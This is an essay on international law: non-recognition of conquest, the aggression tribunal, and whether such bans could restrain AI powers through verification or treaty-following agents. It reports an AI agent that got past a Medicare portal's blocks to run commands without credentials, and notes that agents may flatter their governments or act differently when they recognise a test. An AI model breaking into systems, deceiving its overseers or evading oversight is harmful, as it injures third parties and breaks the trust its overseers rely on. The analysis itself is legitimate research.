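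Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes an outline from October 2026 that would demilitarise Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) and keep Ukraine out of NATO. In November, according to the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, the Americans instead asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas if it could join NATO. The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026) reports that President Zelensky said this was the first time anyone had raised the idea.

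States can agree to a ceasefire line or a demilitarised zone without recognising any claim to territory. North and South Korea have had both since 1953. Gleb Bogush, a Russian international lawyer, writes in The Insider that peace deals often contain such lines, but that recognising an annexation legitimises the result of aggression and violates peremptory norms. The phrase "de facto Russian" falls somewhere between the two. If it means only that Russia controls the land, other states can probably accept it without breaching their duty of non-recognition. The clause on the vacated part of Donetsk could not be read as describing only control.

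Under article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. This weakens an argument Russia could make, that states may sell or cede land by treaty and nobody should object if Ukraine itself signs. A paper from IFHV, a research institute in Bochum, argues against reading the article so strictly that it blocks a peace treaty while Russian troops remain in Ukraine. That concern is reasonable, because a rule meant to protect victims of aggression should not stop them from making concessions for peace. But Ukraine can make concessions without transferring title, by agreeing to a ceasefire or even a withdrawal. The International Law Commission (ILC) also wrote in 2001 that a waiver the violator extracts from its victim does not end all other states' interest in a just settlement.

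Putin denies that Ukraine has anything to cede. "This is not their territory, it is the territory of historical Russia," he said in October, in an interview that Meduza quotes. Formally, this accepts the ban on conquest, because it claims that the land was already Russian. But almost every government could find an old map that supports a claim on a neighbour. Kenya's ambassador made this point at the Security Council days before the invasion of 2022, recalling that African states had kept their colonial borders to avoid endless wars over older borders.

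### Iran, Venezuela and Congo

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and military commanders, and the United States joined by striking three nuclear sites. Israel said it had to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Security Council it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Most specialists were unconvinced, because they think self-defence requires an attack that has begun or is at least imminent. Russia and China condemned the attacks, while the G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

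The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Outlook India's *What's Changed Since Nuremberg Trials?* reports that the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, called those strikes a grave violation of the UN Charter. In 1981 the United States joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor. No such resolution could pass in 2026, because the United States was one of the attackers and could veto it. If more governments come to accept strikes on weapons that an enemy has not yet built, the exception for self-defence will expand and the ban on force will cover fewer cases.

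On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The American ambassador told the Security Council that this was a law enforcement operation, not a war. That is a poor argument, because an indictment in New York does not create a legal right to send troops to Caracas. President Trump also talked about running Venezuela and about its oil. Brazil, Mexico, China and Russia condemned the operation, and Argentina's president welcomed it. Many European governments called for respect for international law without saying who had broken it.

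Days later Trump told *The New York Times* that he did not need international law, but added that his government had to follow it, depending on the definition. He had also refused for months to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark by force, though at Davos later that January he said he would not use it. A state has to claim a legal right if it wants to change custom, and remarks like these are not quite claims of a right to conquer. But they also give the ban none of the support that the judges found in the excuses of the 1980s. Janina Dill, an Oxford specialist whom Quell quotes, says that powerful states now "perform disdain for international law".

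Weaker states still have to be more careful than powerful ones. In early 2025, rebels with Rwandan support captured the largest cities in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Rwanda denied backing them and described its own measures as defensive. That February, the Security Council unanimously told Rwanda's army to stop supporting the rebels and leave Congolese territory, and the United States imposed sanctions on a Rwandan minister. The rebels kept the cities despite the resolution and the sanctions.

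### Half a century of non-recognition

Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and its troops have stayed in the north since. In 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared an independent state there. The Security Council called the declaration invalid and asked other states not to recognise the new state, and only Turkey has recognised it.

The policy has hurt the north. Commercial flights go through Turkey. In 1994 the European Union's highest court told members not to accept the northern authorities' certificates for fruit and potatoes, which shut much of the north's produce out of its main market. The European Court of Human Rights held that Greek Cypriots who had fled still owned their homes, and Turkey eventually paid damages. None of this has made the Turkish army leave. In 2010 the human rights court required owners to apply to a property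 commission in the north before bringing a case to Strasbourg. The judges said this did not amount to recognition, but they also thought it could be unfair to give every house back after 35 years.

The Baltic states are the best example of non-recognition working. The United States and many other governments never accepted the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. For half a century this changed almost nothing for the people who lived there. But when Soviet power collapsed, the three countries could resume their independence as states that had never lawfully ceased to exist. Non-recognition preserves a claim until other circumstances change, which may take longer than a lifetime.

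Non-recognition also weakens when important states abandon it. In 2019 the United States recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights, although in 1981 it had voted for the resolution that declared Israel's annexation void. In 2020 it recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara. Hardly any other states followed on the Golan Heights, but several governments have since moved towards Morocco's position. If the United States recognised Crimea as Russian, it would be abandoning non-recognition again, but for the first time over land that another permanent member of the Security Council had seized.

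### A tribunal that has to wait

States can also try to prosecute the people who planned an invasion. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but not for starting the war, because Russia is not a member and the ICC's rules bar it from prosecuting nationals of non-members for aggression. The Security Council could refer the case to the ICC despite that rule, but Russia can veto a referral. In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022, responded by agreeing to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine (Manke, 2026, *Realities of War, Ideals of Law*).

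The tribunal will try only the most senior political and military leaders. The Council of Europe's *80 years after Nuremberg and Tokyo* explains that the tribunal will rest on Ukraine's authority over crimes committed on its territory, and that it can try defendants in their absence. Thirty-six states and the European Union support it. In late November 2026 it was still waiting for the governance and funding arrangements it needed to start work.

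The court's most serious limit concerns the "troika" of head of state, head of government and foreign minister. In 2024 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly called for a court where personal immunity would not apply, but the governments agreed to something weaker (Uribe Bustamante, 2026, *Rethinking Personal Immunities before International Courts*). The judge cannot confirm an indictment against a member of the troika until that person leaves office or someone presents a waiver of immunity. Putin can therefore protect himself by staying in power. Generals and other ministers do not have this protection.

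Uribe Bustamante wants the debate on immunity to focus more on the gravity of aggression and less on whether the tribunal counts as an international court. The ICJ's 2012 ruling against Italy would be an obstacle, because it held that the seriousness of a wrong does not settle which court may hear it. Others object that a court for a single war makes aggression look like a crime that only Russia commits. A more general solution would be to let the ICC treat aggression like the other crimes it tries. Nuremberg Academy describes an amendment that would end the special exclusion of non-members, but the ICC's members could not agree on it in July 2025 and postponed the question until 2029. Meanwhile, the United States has been trying to weaken the ICC. The German criminal lawyer Claus Kreß points out that the US announced sanctions on the court itself in October 2026, after earlier sanctions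 on individual judges and prosecutors (Kreß (2026), in *Ein Tag von shakespearescher Dramatik*).

### Forced labour and the duty not to assist

Governments can refuse to recognise an annexation fairly easily, because it involves a claim to a specific territory. It is less clear what they should withhold when another state forces people to pick cotton. Berkes (2026), in *Article 41 ARSIWA in Action?*, argues that the European Union's Forced Labour Regulation may be particularly well suited to carrying out the duties not to recognise the results of a serious breach and not to help maintain them. The regulation bans products made with forced labour from being sold in the Union or exported from it. The European Commission published guidelines and a database of risks in June 2026, and enforcement begins on 14 December 2027.

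His suggestion makes practical sense. Buying the cotton helps to pay for the abuse, so refusing to buy it withholds help, which a diplomatic statement does not. But the regulation does not closely match the legal duties. Those duties arise only when a state has seriously breached a peremptory norm, whereas the regulation covers any producer, including a private farm in Italy, and forced labour is a wider category than slavery. The European Union could also have adopted the regulation to protect consumers' consciences or its own manufacturers, so it is weak evidence that governments believe the law requires them to act. The regulation's effect will depend on investigations, since European authorities have to establish that a particular product involved forced labour, and a government that runs the camps is unlikely to let them in.

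### Is the ban on force dead?

Mary Ellen O'Connell, the natural lawyer mentioned earlier, writes that "the law against war appears to be dead" in an article summarised by the University of Notre Dame, where she teaches. Besides Russia, she lists as violators the states that invaded Iraq in 2003; Turkey, Israel and the United States in Syria; Rwanda in Congo; and India in Pakistan. She puts much of the blame on positivism, because positivists argue that states with large armies can change international law through their conduct. She also blames the United States and its allies, which after the Cold War claimed privileges to use force that the Charter does not give them.

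The second charge is stronger than the first. Under the ILC's positivist test, a few military powers cannot change a peremptory norm, because a very large majority of states would have to accept the change. O'Connell also says that the ban belongs to natural law and "does not shrink or disappear", so presumably she means that respect for the ban has died, which is easier to believe than that the ban itself has. Her remedy is for leading states to set an example by obeying the law, which a positivist could support as it stands.

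Lawyers have declared Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force, dead before. In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), the American lawyer Thomas Franck concluded that the great powers had made the ban meaningless through their wars and their excuses. Louis Henkin replied a year later that it had survived, because most states still obeyed it and none wanted to abolish it. Twenty years after Franck's article, the Security Council used the Charter to reverse Iraq's conquest of Kuwait. The ban may be weaker now, but as in 1970, a long list of violations does not settle whether it has survived.

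The law has never treated strong and weak states alike. In *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*, an address given at Nuremberg in October 2026, Kreß (2026) traced the crime of aggression from the Treaty of Versailles, which called aggression only an offence against "international morality", to the judgment of 1946, which called it "the supreme international crime". He called that breakthrough imperfect. The Soviet Union sat in judgment although it had itself attacked Poland, the Baltic states and Finland. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, insisted in his opening speech that the law would have to condemn aggression by the judging nations too. No international court has convicted anyone of aggression since the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials.

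Under Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction, nearly all of these governments disputed how the ban applied. Russia claimed self-defence and an old title to territory, the United States cited an earlier resolution, self-defence and law enforcement, and Rwanda denied the facts. None proposed that states should again be free to conquer one another, so the ban has survived as a norm that governments feel they must get around. The distinction is less helpful with an American president who says he doesn't need international law, because he isn't proposing a different rule for everyone. It can also miss a gradual loss of support. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution that reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed with 93 votes, compared with 141 in March 2022, although some of the governments that didn't vote for it probably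 only wanted to avoid interfering with Washington's negotiations.

General recognition of Russia's annexations would be much stronger evidence against the ban than another invasion. The norm depends on what the great majority of states accept, and dozens of governments treating conquered land as Russian would show far more about that than one state's breach. So far, even the governments pressing Ukraine to give up land have mostly used phrases such as "de facto" and "demilitarised zone", which let them avoid saying that Russia now owns what it took.

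## Would the same mechanisms hold among AI powers?

Suppose four states, each with the firms it hosts, control the world's strongest AI systems. Each can seriously harm the others, but none can rule the rest. One power might instead get far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone, or strong AI might become cheap enough for dozens of states. The four-power case most resembles the present legal order, because the states that a norm binds would also have to uphold it.

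A group this small has an advantage over one of nearly two hundred governments, because each of the three bystanders to a breach knows that the others will notice if it stays out and that the response may fail without it. The joint boycott that Hadfield and Weingast modelled also works best in a small group. But a single bystander can ruin the response by siding with the violator, since that removes a third of the expected pressure, and states without strong AI may have little to withhold.

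### When a breach is hard to see

Bystanders can't respond to a breach they don't know about. In the earlier example of permanent exclusion, where other states detect 80 per cent of breaches, the threat deters breaches that would gain a state up to 14.4.

AI could make detection much less likely. Everyone can see an army cross a border, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines or train a forbidden model. A finished model is a file that someone can copy. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may not notice, or may not know whether a government ordered it. If the chance of detection falls to 0.3, exclusion deters only violations whose gain is at most 5.4.

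A breach might also succeed so completely that nobody could punish it. A power that secretly built an AI able to disable its rivals' weapons would have little to fear from a boycott afterwards. If *s* is the probability that a breach puts the violator beyond punishment, the condition for compliance becomes

*g* ≤ *p*(1 − *s*)δ*c*/(1 − δ).

| Chance of detection (*p*) | Chance of being beyond punishment (*s*) | Largest gain that exclusion deters |
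|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 8.55 |

If detection is poor and a violator has a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the threat of punishment is less than a fifth as strong as it was originally. The gain *g* would probably also be larger, since a state would benefit greatly from a breach that put it beyond punishment.

The harm from exclusion could rise or fall. For now it would be large, because the most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that depend on Dutch machines, and no power makes everything it needs. But a power whose AI systems could design and run its own factories would need the others less. Halving the benefits the others can withhold would halve every figure in the last column.

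Better verification helps less if it detects violations late. Raising the chance of detection to 0.95 lifts the original figure to 17.1, but only to 8.55 if half of all violators still escape punishment. Inspectors who found a forbidden project a year before it was finished would also lower the chance of escape, because the other powers would still have time to act against it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI powers would deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. If sabotage meant bombing a data centre, the attacker would have to call this self-defence against a weapon that did not yet exist, as Israel did when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Enforcing a prohibition on seeking dominance would then weaken the ban on aggression.

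### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report that draws on 18 expert interviews, explains that rivals would want verification because a state that limits its own AI without knowing whether others do the same may put itself at a disadvantage. Researchers have proposed security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, inspections and whistleblower protections. The report describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI, but finds that researchers have hardly examined how to combine such tools or put them into practice, which makes it hard to judge what is feasible.

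In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also concede that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet. They are still hopeful because access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors can visit a data centre even if its chips cannot report on themselves.

The most practical method is therefore inspection, which governments tend to dislike because inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a rival is obeying may also see its military secrets. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about building treaty obligations into AI agents, notes that this trade-off has undercut arms control agreements before. Even so, from 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, under a treaty that banned a class of missiles. But verification did not save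 that treaty, which ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and Russia denied it.

The 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, is a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Western governments learned about in detail only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A rule about very large data centres would be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, because such centres use a lot of electricity and need thousands of scarce chips. A rule about what people do with a small or stolen model would be closer to the biological case. None of this research supports a particular value for *p*, and 0.95 is a target rather than an estimate.

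### A ban that cannot afford one failure

The ban on conquest has survived many breaches, and it can count as a success because conquests are much rarer than they once were. A ban on releasing an engineered pandemic, or on building an AI that its makers cannot control, would be useless if it were broken as often, because the first breach might kill the people who would otherwise have condemned it.

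Suppose that ten actors each have a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking such a ban in any year, independently of one another. Each would go 200 years between breaches on average. But ten actors over 50 years have 500 chances to fail, so the probability of at least one breach is about 92 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). To hold that risk to 10 per cent, each actor's yearly chance would have to be about one in 4,700.

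The calculation is rough, and some of its assumptions are too pessimistic. If only one breach in ten ended in catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe over 50 years would be about 22 per cent. The actors would not behave independently either, since an arms race could lead several of them to commit breaches at once and a near miss could make them all more careful. With two actors instead of ten, the chance of a breach falls to 39 per cent, which is an argument for keeping the most dangerous systems in few hands. But fewer actors also means fewer bystanders to punish a breach, so each actor's yearly chance of committing one might rise above 0.5 per cent.

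For this kind of danger, a penalty after the event is of little use except as a deterrent. Governments could instead forbid an earlier step that others could notice and stop in time. Nearly every state would have to agree that this step is wrong, even though it will often have legitimate uses. That would be harder than agreeing that genocide is wrong, because many governments would defend a large data centre, while hardly anyone defends genocide.

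### The agent in the Medicare portal

Peremptory norms apply mainly to states, but private companies build most advanced AI, and AI agents increasingly act without a person approving each step. A case from 2026 shows how poorly the law fits these companies and agents.

In June, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine during an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. According to Information Age's *OpenAI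 agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The Australian government did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs, and reported it on 10 September in an email to a mailbox for public tip-offs. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). A government that missed a clumsy intrusion by an agent nobody was trying to hide might also miss a deliberate one.

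Australia could hold the United States responsible for the intrusion if it counted as an act of the United States. Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission finished in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of others who exercise governmental authority, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for private conduct that it adopts as its own. In 1980 the ICJ held that Iran had done this by approving the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran by militants. Nothing made public about OpenAI's test fits any of these categories. The company was evaluating its own product, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States.

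A state must also exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable care that people on its territory do not harm the rights of other states. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that this duty covers harm by privately run AI agents, and quotes the international lawyer Talita Dias, who finds that most states that have taken a position apply the duty to online harm as well. The claim would probably fail on the facts of June 2026, because the American government could hardly have prevented something that OpenAI itself had not noticed. The next such claim would be stronger, because OpenAI agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and a government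 that knows about several incidents has more reason to regulate the companies that cause them. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) similarly argues that repeated hacks would make it easier to argue in civil lawsuits that a company should have foreseen the next one.

The portal case involved no peremptory norm. But suppose a company's agent shut down a country's electricity in midwinter and thousands of people died. The country could call this aggression if an army had done it, but because a company's agent did, it might be able to claim only that the host state had been careless. The ICJ made a similar distinction in the case against Serbia over Srebrenica.

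Criminal law may not fill the gap. Genocide requires intent, and an AI agent might cause mass deaths that nobody intended. American hacking law also requires intent, and law firms cited by Minnesota Lawyer said no court had decided how to establish it when an AI program causes an intrusion. Australia's taskforce is also considering whether a crime took place and whether existing law is adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

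Legal responsibility should be clearer when a government runs the agent itself. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that there is a "responsibility gap" even here, because the rules on attribution don't automatically cover the acts of AI agents, and proposes reading the 2001 articles so that they do. The gap is probably narrower than the paper suggests. A state is already responsible for a soldier who exceeds his orders while acting as a soldier, and it would be odd if a government could escape responsibility by replacing him with software. But the government could still claim that the agent's act was an accident, and its rivals would have to decide quickly whether to believe it. An article in Just Security warns that rogue agents on government cyber operations could cause an escalation far more dangerous than the recent company incidents.

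### Subordinates who don't refuse

A government needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse, like the prison guard mentioned earlier, or talk to a journalist. Replacing these people with AI agents could remove this check without any change in the law.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that an AI agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law would break treaties more readily than a person would. Such an agent would have no moral objection to an order to break one, would be less likely to leak, and wouldn't fear foreign sanctions, prison or the end of its career. The article also cites experiments in which people cheated more when they could delegate a task to a machine, partly because machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. With such agents, a ruler who wanted to commit an atrocity would need fewer human accomplices.

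Engineers could also build agents that are more law-abiding than the people they replace. It is hard to say how much legal norms influence current models. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight leading language models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which, such as military posturing and economic pressure, counted as escalation. In the English-language games, players escalated 10.7 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt, 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9 per cent when it emphasised *jus cogens* and Greenland's right to self-determination.

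Adl and Williams's comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that legal framing can offset the effect of coercive framing, because the two prompts belonged to separate conditions and the legal prompt only matched the neutral one. Their mixed condition is better suited to the question. The English sample included 317 games, about an eighth of the total, that appear to have come from a mock program instead of real calls to a model. The study also had no group of human players for comparison.

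All eight models in the experiment escalated more under the coercive prompt, although the increase was tiny for one. This suggests that an AI adviser's recommendations can depend heavily on how an official describes a crisis. A minister who wants aggressive advice may be able to get it by choosing the right wording. The experiment is not evidence of how Denmark or the United States would behave, since language models played both.

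### Agents that check the treaty first

The same technology might solve an old problem in bargaining between states. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that a state acts only through its agents, so other states will hesitate to make a deal with it unless it can show that those agents will comply. Law-following AI agents, as proposed, would serve their users but refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call this a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology. *Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agreements between states.

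Two governments would choose a treaty and configure their AI agents to obey it. Before accepting a task, an agent would look for provisions the task might breach, work out what they mean in the circumstances, and consult other legal sources if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse the task if the risk exceeded an agreed level. In principle, a government could no longer order its agents to cheat, and its rivals would need fewer inspections to trust it.

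The optimists have some evidence that machines can handle the legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading student competition in international law, where they received average to superior scores. Judges praised the arguments' organisation but found the legal analysis weak.

Peremptory norms would be harder for an agent to apply than a treaty, because most of them rest on custom. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary law and found that the models could describe the right method for identifying it. Further questioning showed that the models had not used that method, but had searched generally and drawn on unsuitable material, such as reports by non-profit groups, instead of looking for what states do and accept as law.

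An agent that checks its conduct only against a designated treaty would also fail to notice if the treaty was void because it conflicted with a peremptory norm.

An agent might also learn to please its government. Training often rewards answers that users like, and *Treaty-Following AI* warns that agents could offer strained interpretations that suit the state they work for. The American lawyers who redefined "severe" pain in 2002 gave their government this kind of interpretation. An agent could do so thousands of times a day, with arguments too sophisticated for a human reviewer to fault. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The article accepts that today's agents are too brittle for the scheme, which is meant for more capable ones.

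Even if an AI agent followed treaties perfectly, much of the verification problem would remain. Each power would need to know that its rival runs the treaty-following version, hasn't altered it since the last inspection, and doesn't keep a second set of agents without the constraint. Checking software may be easier than watching everything a government does, but *p* stays low if inspectors can't find the second set.

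### Does the enforcer become the ruler?

If each government's own AI agents refuse to break a treaty, no world government has to enforce it. This appeals to people who want a few firm prohibitions without a sovereign. But a government that can install the constraint can probably also remove it, perhaps in the crisis when it matters most. To prevent this, the AI powers would have to give up control to something none of them could switch off.

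The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and *What is lock-in* repeats this definition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says one form a singleton could take is a strong set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcing itself. By that standard, a system of peremptory norms that no state could break might be a singleton even without a world government.

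Whether an automated enforcer would amount to a ruler depends on how much it decides. A system that blocked genocide and left everything else to governments would rule very little. But somebody has to decide what counts as genocide, aggression or self-defence, and those disputes are hard to settle even when the loser can ignore the answer. If the enforcer could stop any army on earth, whoever controlled its interpretation of "aggression" would have a say in every war. The system would also need protection against tampering, which is a reason to give it still more power. Automated enforcement could therefore remove the need for a sovereign only if the rules were interpreted by a body that the enforcer did not control and that could still restrain it.

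Such a system might also last a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to run institutions that pursued those values for at least millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds, whereas software can make exact copies and check them against the original. They argue that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Peremptory norms are created by a similar majority today, but that majority can later change its mind.

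These claims are about what is possible, and sceptics have good reason to doubt that anyone would manage it. Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in his essays on the importance of this century, but later listed it among their weakest points in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". An institution meant to last for millions of years would have to work correctly from the start, and engineers cannot yet make an agent reliably obey a simple list of rules. Rival powers would also have to trust the finished system more than they trust one another. But a much weaker version could still do harm, since a system that held for two centuries would outlast everyone alive when it began.

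### Would amendment still be possible?

If machines had perfectly enforced the law of nations as American judges understood it in 1825, they would have returned captured Africans to slave traders. The law changed because governments, judges and campaigners challenged it, and sometimes because people broke it.

Rules under automated enforcement could still be changed. The AI powers could write an amendment procedure into their agreement, and agents that followed the text would follow the amended text too. This might improve on the present position, because software would need an exact number in place of today's undefined "very large" majority, and governments would have to vote on a known day.

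It would be difficult to choose how many powers must agree before a rule can be changed. If three of four AI powers could relax a ban on some catastrophic weapon, the ban would give the fourth little assurance. If all four had to agree, one of them could keep a mistaken rule in place for as long as the system lasted. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open when such treaties should allow a state to withdraw. A right to withdraw would make the ban no firmer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003.

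Informal change would suffer more. States adjust peremptory norms mainly by arguing over what they cover, which has weakened some norms, as with torture, and strengthened others, as in the Rohingya case. An enforcer that kept to the original meaning would have blocked the American lawyers of 2002, but it might also have accepted Myanmar's defence. One that updated its interpretation as opinion changed could do better or worse, depending on whose opinion it followed. Very few people would object to a permanent ban on genocide, but they might hesitate to make the 1948 definition permanent too, which omits political groups.

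## Could a limit on AI become a peremptory norm?

Some limits on AI need no new norm. The ban on genocide applies whatever weapon the killers use, so a government that exterminated a minority with autonomous drones would violate it. But states would have to create a ban on a kind of AI or on a particular use of it. The ban would then have to pass the two-step test, which requires that it be a rule of general international law and that states also accept that no agreement can set it aside.

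### Genocide by drone

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the weapon relies on sensor data and preset target characteristics, so the operator may not know what it will hit, or when. The law on conduct in war already applies to such weapons, and its basic rules are on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers is still bound by those rules, even though the machine chose the targets.

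Autonomous weapons could make genocidal intent easier to prove, because a weapon that selects people by ethnicity needs a target profile, and investigators might recover the file. Intent would be harder to prove if the system had learned its own pattern. If its makers trained it to attack "likely militants" and it killed mostly members of one ethnic group, the commander could say he had only meant to hit militants. He might still be guilty of launching indiscriminate attacks, which does not require intent to destroy a group.

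These norms cover harm that people cause with AI deliberately or with gross disregard for civilians, but they don't clearly cover a company that builds a system nobody can control.

### Does the law already oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They claim that nobody can rule out extinction caused by AI. They then apply the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. They also argue that the human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

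For the first premise, which is factual, the article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language processing thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It also concedes that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. That disagreement makes the second premise harder to apply, because the precautionary principle developed mainly for environmental dangers that scientists had some evidence for. If a disputed danger is enough, the principle could justify restricting almost any technology. It could also count against the restrictions, since people die when a useful medicine is delayed. Druzin and colleagues reply, fairly, that nobody would be left to correct a mistake that led to extinction.

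The legal status of the precautionary principle is also not settled enough to support the argument. In 1998, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether the principle had become customary law. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" in that direction. Both cases concerned health or the environment, so applying the principle to AI would be a further step.

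None of the premises rests securely on a peremptory norm. The right to life comes closest. In 2001 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, gave it as an example of a peremptory right, although the ILC's list omits it. But the committee's view is most persuasive for the ban on arbitrary killing, and the article's argument depends on a duty to protect people from private companies. That duty is part of ordinary international law and requires states to take reasonable steps. The Congo's case against Rwanda showed that a ban's peremptory status does not extend to related rules.

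Suppose the United States and Britain signed a treaty not to regulate their AI companies. The treaty would be void if the duty to regulate were peremptory. If the duty were part of ordinary law, the treaty would be valid, though both governments might have to answer to other states for neglecting their duty. China could also point out that it signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

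The Human Rights Committee has already used the right to life against another dangerous technology, nuclear weapons. Škiljan (2026), in *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion*, quotes its view that using them is incompatible with that right, and that states must stop developing them and destroy their stockpiles. The nuclear-armed states still have their stockpiles. Governments that want to regulate AI can cite Druzin and colleagues, but others will probably find their argument easy to resist.

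### Testing a promise about nuclear launches

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule requiring such control is probably the best candidate for a peremptory norm about AI. It is short, hardly any government defends the opposite in public, and nuclear-armed states would give up little by accepting it, because their leaders want to keep that decision for themselves.

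Several other states have accepted something similar. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of actions critical to any decision to use nuclear weapons. India told the United Nations in October 2026 that the decision "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

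The widest support came in December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

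Three of the states that voted no had made the 2022 pledge, and governments can oppose a resolution because of its wording or the forum, so those votes don't show that the nuclear-armed states want machines to decide. But no nuclear-armed state has yet supported the rule in the only text that addressed it to all states.

The practice needed for the first step seems to exist, since no state is known to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union came closest in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order after a nuclear strike had killed the leadership, but by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. It is harder to show that states keep humans in control because they think the law requires it. The 2022 pledge was a statement of policy, the Lima accounts referred to a "need", and India said "should". A government that changed its mind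 could therefore describe this as a change of policy rather than a breach of law.

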